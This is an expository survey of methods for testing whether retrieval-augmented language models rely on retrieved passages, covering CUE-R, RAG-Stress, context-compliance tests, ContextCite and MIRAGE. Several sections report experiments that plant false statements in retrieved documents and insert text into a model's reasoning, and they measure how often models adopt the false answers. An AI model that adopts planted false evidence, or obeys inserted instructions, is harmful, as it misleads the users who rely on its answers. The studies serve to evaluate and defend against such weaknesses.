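| £6, stated only in the first passage | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| £6, stated in both | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Galileo, stated in both | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The first passage has an effect of 0.91 on the first claim, 0.02 on the second and 0 on the third. The model relies on retrieved text as much for the second claim as for the first, but this shows only when both passages are removed. Testing every combination takes 32 runs for five passages and more than a million for 20.

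The third result is ambiguous because the model may have ignored the passages, or it may have taken "Galileo" from them and answered from memory once they were removed. Altering the passages can distinguish these explanations. If both named Kepler instead and the model answered "Kepler", it would have been taking its answer from them.

Abbas and colleagues tested this by replacing numbers and dates in the passages with false ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, so removing the passages would have suggested that it didn't need them. Yet when given the altered passages, it followed them and gave the false value for 191 of those claims (87%).

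### CUE-R

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) altered one passage at a time in an ordinary RAG system. They gave a model the five passages that BM25 ranked highest and asked for a short answer, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a list of the passages it had used. Then they picked one passage and ran the model three more times, once with the passage removed, once with another passage on a related topic in its place, and once with a second copy of the passage added.

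The table gives the share of correct answers. There were 200 questions in the first row and 100 in each of the others.

| Model and dataset | Original | Removed | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, HotpotQA | 58.5% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen-3 8B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 54% | 39% | 37% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2, HotpotQA | 69% | 48% | 49% | 67% |

In the first row, correct answers fell from 117 to 57, so at least 60 of the 117 depended on the removed passage. This is strong evidence that the model relied on the removed passages, but they were not typical, because Jain and Vedam picked, where possible, a passage that the model said it had used and that the dataset marks as evidence.

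Replacing the passage did about as much harm as removing it, so most of the harm came from losing the evidence rather than from adding the substitute. In a further test on about 99 questions, accuracy was 35.4% whether the substitute was random, similar to the question or similar to the removed passage.

The prompt also told the model to answer only from the passages, so some of its reliance on them comes from following instructions. Asked for the population of the county that contains Brown State Fishing Lake, Qwen correctly answered 9,984, but without the passage on Brown County, Kansas, it answered "Unknown". Under this prompt, a model able to give the figure without the passage might also have answered "Unknown". When Jain and Vedam supplied no passages and told Qwen to use its own knowledge, it answered 22% of the HotpotQA questions correctly.

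CUE-R measures three things besides the quality of the answer. Grounding is the share of the passages on the model's list that the dataset marks as evidence. Confidence error is the distance between the stated confidence and 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. Trace divergence combines several changes:

- Trace divergence = 0.5 × change in the list of passages used + 0.3 if the answer changed + 0.2 × change in confidence

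The change in the list is 1 minus the fraction of all listed passages that appear on both lists. After removal, Qwen's grounding on HotpotQA fell from 0.82 to 0.39, its confidence error rose from 0.42 to 0.64, and trace divergence was 0.63. Part of the divergence is automatic, because a model can't list a passage that is no longer there. If it lists passages 1 and 2 at first and only passage 2 after passage 1 is removed, divergence is 0.25 even if the answer and confidence stay the same.

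Duplication avoids this problem. It left accuracy at 58.5% but produced a divergence of 0.07, which Jain and Vedam take as evidence that a copy changes how the model uses its passages. They don't compare this with the divergence from rerunning an unchanged prompt, so some of it may be noise. The lists are also the model's own reports, which may not match what influenced it.

### Removing two passages together

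Jain and Vedam also tested 51 HotpotQA questions for which BM25 had found two gold passages. Removing one lowered average F1 by 0.21, removing the other lowered it by 0.19, and removing both lowered it by 0.49. Jain and Vedam conclude that the passages interact, but these averages would look much the same if some questions depended only on the first passage and others only on the second. It is fairer to compare the removals within each question. On average, removing both passages lowered a question's F1 by only 0.05 more than removing whichever single passage lowered it more.

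Individual questions give clearer evidence of interaction. In seven of the 51, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both did. One of these questions had passages on the *Animorphs* book series and on *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*, and the model named the right series when it had either passage but a different series when it had neither. In these seven questions each passage was enough without the other, as with the two passages on the price of parking, although Jain and Vedam describe such passages as jointly necessary.

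### Editing one statement

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, tested whether false evidence can replace an answer that a model already had right. They first asked each question without documents. Then they supplied documents in which they had edited one statement to support a specific false answer, such as *Uncharted* instead of *Tomb Raider*. Their main score is:

- Misleading rate = questions on which the model gives the planted false answer ÷ questions it answered correctly without documents

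They used a strict instruction, which told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and a soft one, which told it to prefer its own knowledge when the documents contradicted well-known facts. The table gives each system's misleading rate on TriviaQA for five of the 15 systems, averaged over three positions of the false answer within the edited document.

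| Model | Strict | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 26.0% |
| Search-R1 | 49.6% | 41.3% |

The strict instruction raised the rate by 11 to 14 points on each of the three general question sets, averaged across all the systems. On English medical exam questions, GPT-5.6 switched to the false answer in 21.4% of cases with the strict instruction and 9.8% with the soft one.

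A model that adopts the false answer is relying on the documents, because it had given the right answer without them and nothing in the question suggested the false one. It has also given up a correct answer for a wrong one, and this weakness is hard to separate from useful reliance. If a hospital lowers the maximum dose of a drug after a model's training ends, the model should follow the new guideline over its memory, but a model that does so may also repeat a typing error in the guideline. A misleading rate of zero would therefore be worrying in a system meant to supply newer information, even though it would show that the model resisted the false documents.

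The strict instruction had little visible benefit in these tests. With unedited documents, the seven API models averaged about 90% accuracy under either instruction. On a separate set of 500 questions, Zhou and colleagues found that the strict instruction raised the misleading rates of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B by 14.0 and 9.7 points. Correct documents fixed 70% to 73% of these two models' wrong answers, with no clear difference between the instructions.

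A model can have a low misleading rate and still use the documents, since the other documents may have supported the true answer. The results also depend heavily on how the passages are edited. Abbas and colleagues at first changed values in the text of passages but not in their titles, which roughly doubled the share of answers that seemed to come from memory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also kept the original value more often when the edits were less plausible. It did so in 4.6% of cases when dates were moved by two to five years, and in 16.3% when dates were moved by 120 to 200 years.

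A model can also report what a passage states and warn that it looks wrong, as Qwen2.5-14B did in about a quarter of Abbas and colleagues' cases. This is often the most useful response, but RAG-Stress asked for a single short answer, which did not allow for such a warning.

### When passages contradict what the model knows

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines context compliance as retrieved text determining the answer even when it contradicts the answer the model would otherwise produce. In the most extreme test, the only text retrieved for each of 500 questions was a common misconception, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Accuracy with an ordinary RAG prompt was 15%. Chen and colleagues didn't ask the same questions without the text, so the result doesn't show how many answers the misconception changed.

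Their larger test paired 2,250 questions with correct text and then with edited text. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84.9% correctly with the correct text and 63.0% with the edited text. Without any text, it answered only 44.7% of the edited set's questions correctly, so the edited text evidently still contained some useful evidence. Three Claude models scored 76% to 79% with the edited text, but Gemini had written the edits, which may have misled another company's models less.

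Adding an instruction to override text that conflicts with established facts raised Gemini's accuracy on the edited text from 63.0% to 73.5%. With a longer prompt, accuracy reached 78.1%. This prompt had the model state the text's answer and the answer from its own knowledge, find the statement behind any conflict, and then choose between the answers. However, the longer prompt lowered accuracy on correct text from 84.9% to 67.2%. At these rates, it would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of the retrieved texts were false.

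Chen and colleagues then tested whether the models' written reasoning affected their answers. They inserted a statement that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the text completely. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, while the Claude models' accuracy barely changed. The insertion was partly an instruction, so Gemini may have just followed it. The Claude results suggest that the models' written accounts of how they settled a conflict may have had little effect on their answers.

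### ContextCite

Removing passages or sentences one at a time takes a separate run for each. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the effects from fewer runs:

1. Remove a random selection of sentences from the retrieved text, keeping each one with a probability of one half.
2. Calculate the probability p that the model would still give its original answer, and convert it to log(p ÷ (1 − p)).
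3. Repeat this at least 32 times with different selections.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the result from which sentences were present. The regression sets most weights to zero, and each sentence's weight is its score.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The method works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. The model doesn't have to write new answers, but the method needs the probabilities of the words in the original one, which many commercial providers don't supply. *AttriBoT* (2024) instead saves computation by using a smaller model to estimate the effects of removal, but the estimates become less accurate as that model gets smaller.

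Random removal also measures the effect of repeated facts better. In the second parking example, removing the first passage lowers the probability of "£6" by 0.02 when the second is present and by 0.92 when it is absent. Averaging the two gives the first passage an effect of 0.47 instead of 0.02. The regression uses converted probabilities, but it attributes an effect to both passages for the same reason.

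Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset. Removing the highest-scoring sentences lowered the probability of the original answer at least as much as removing sentences picked by attention weights, gradients or similarity of wording. The scores also predicted the effects of new random removals well. Both checks show that ContextCite estimates the effects of removal well, but not that removal can identify where an answer came from.

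Abbas and colleagues tested this with their edited passages. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a score correctly orders two randomly chosen claims, one from memory and one from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5. ContextCite scored 0.507 with 64 removals per claim on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and removing one passage at a time scored 0.541. The estimates are rough because only 35 claims came from memory, but neither method was much use for telling the two kinds of claim apart. If a model can produce a fact from memory, or the fact appears in several passages, removing one passage has little effect wherever the answer came from.

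### Reading the model's internal signals

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE (unrelated to the MiRAGE judge in the TREC tests). MIRAGE compares the model's predictions for each word of its answer with and without the retrieved text, and picks out the words whose probabilities change most. For each of these, it finds the word that the model would most likely have produced without the text. It then uses gradients, which measure how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in the input, to find the retrieved words that made the actual word more likely relative to the alternative. MIRAGE cites the passages that contain those retrieved words.

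MIRAGE avoids repeated removals, but it needs a gradient calculation for each selected word and access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. In tests on 1,144 examples in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human labels 79% to 87% of the time, depending on its settings. A separate 11-billion-parameter model that checked whether the passages supported the answers agreed 84% of the time when given machine translations. On longer answers, MIRAGE's citations had an F1 of 45.6, compared with 30.6 for those that Zephyr 7B wrote itself.

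Both tests are weak evidence of whether models rely on the retrieved passages, because the human labels and the model that judged the longer answers recorded only whether a passage supported the answer. Qi and colleagues also tested only answering models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

Abbas and colleagues tested a signal much like MIRAGE's first step, though they didn't run MIRAGE itself. The signal is the change in the model's predictions at the disputed number when the passages are present. Its average AUROC over six models was 0.79, far higher than for removing single passages. But the AUROC fell to 0.65 when they looked only at values that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could already produce without the passages. The signal mostly detects whether the model could produce the fact without the passages, and for most of the facts it could produce, its answers followed the edited passages.
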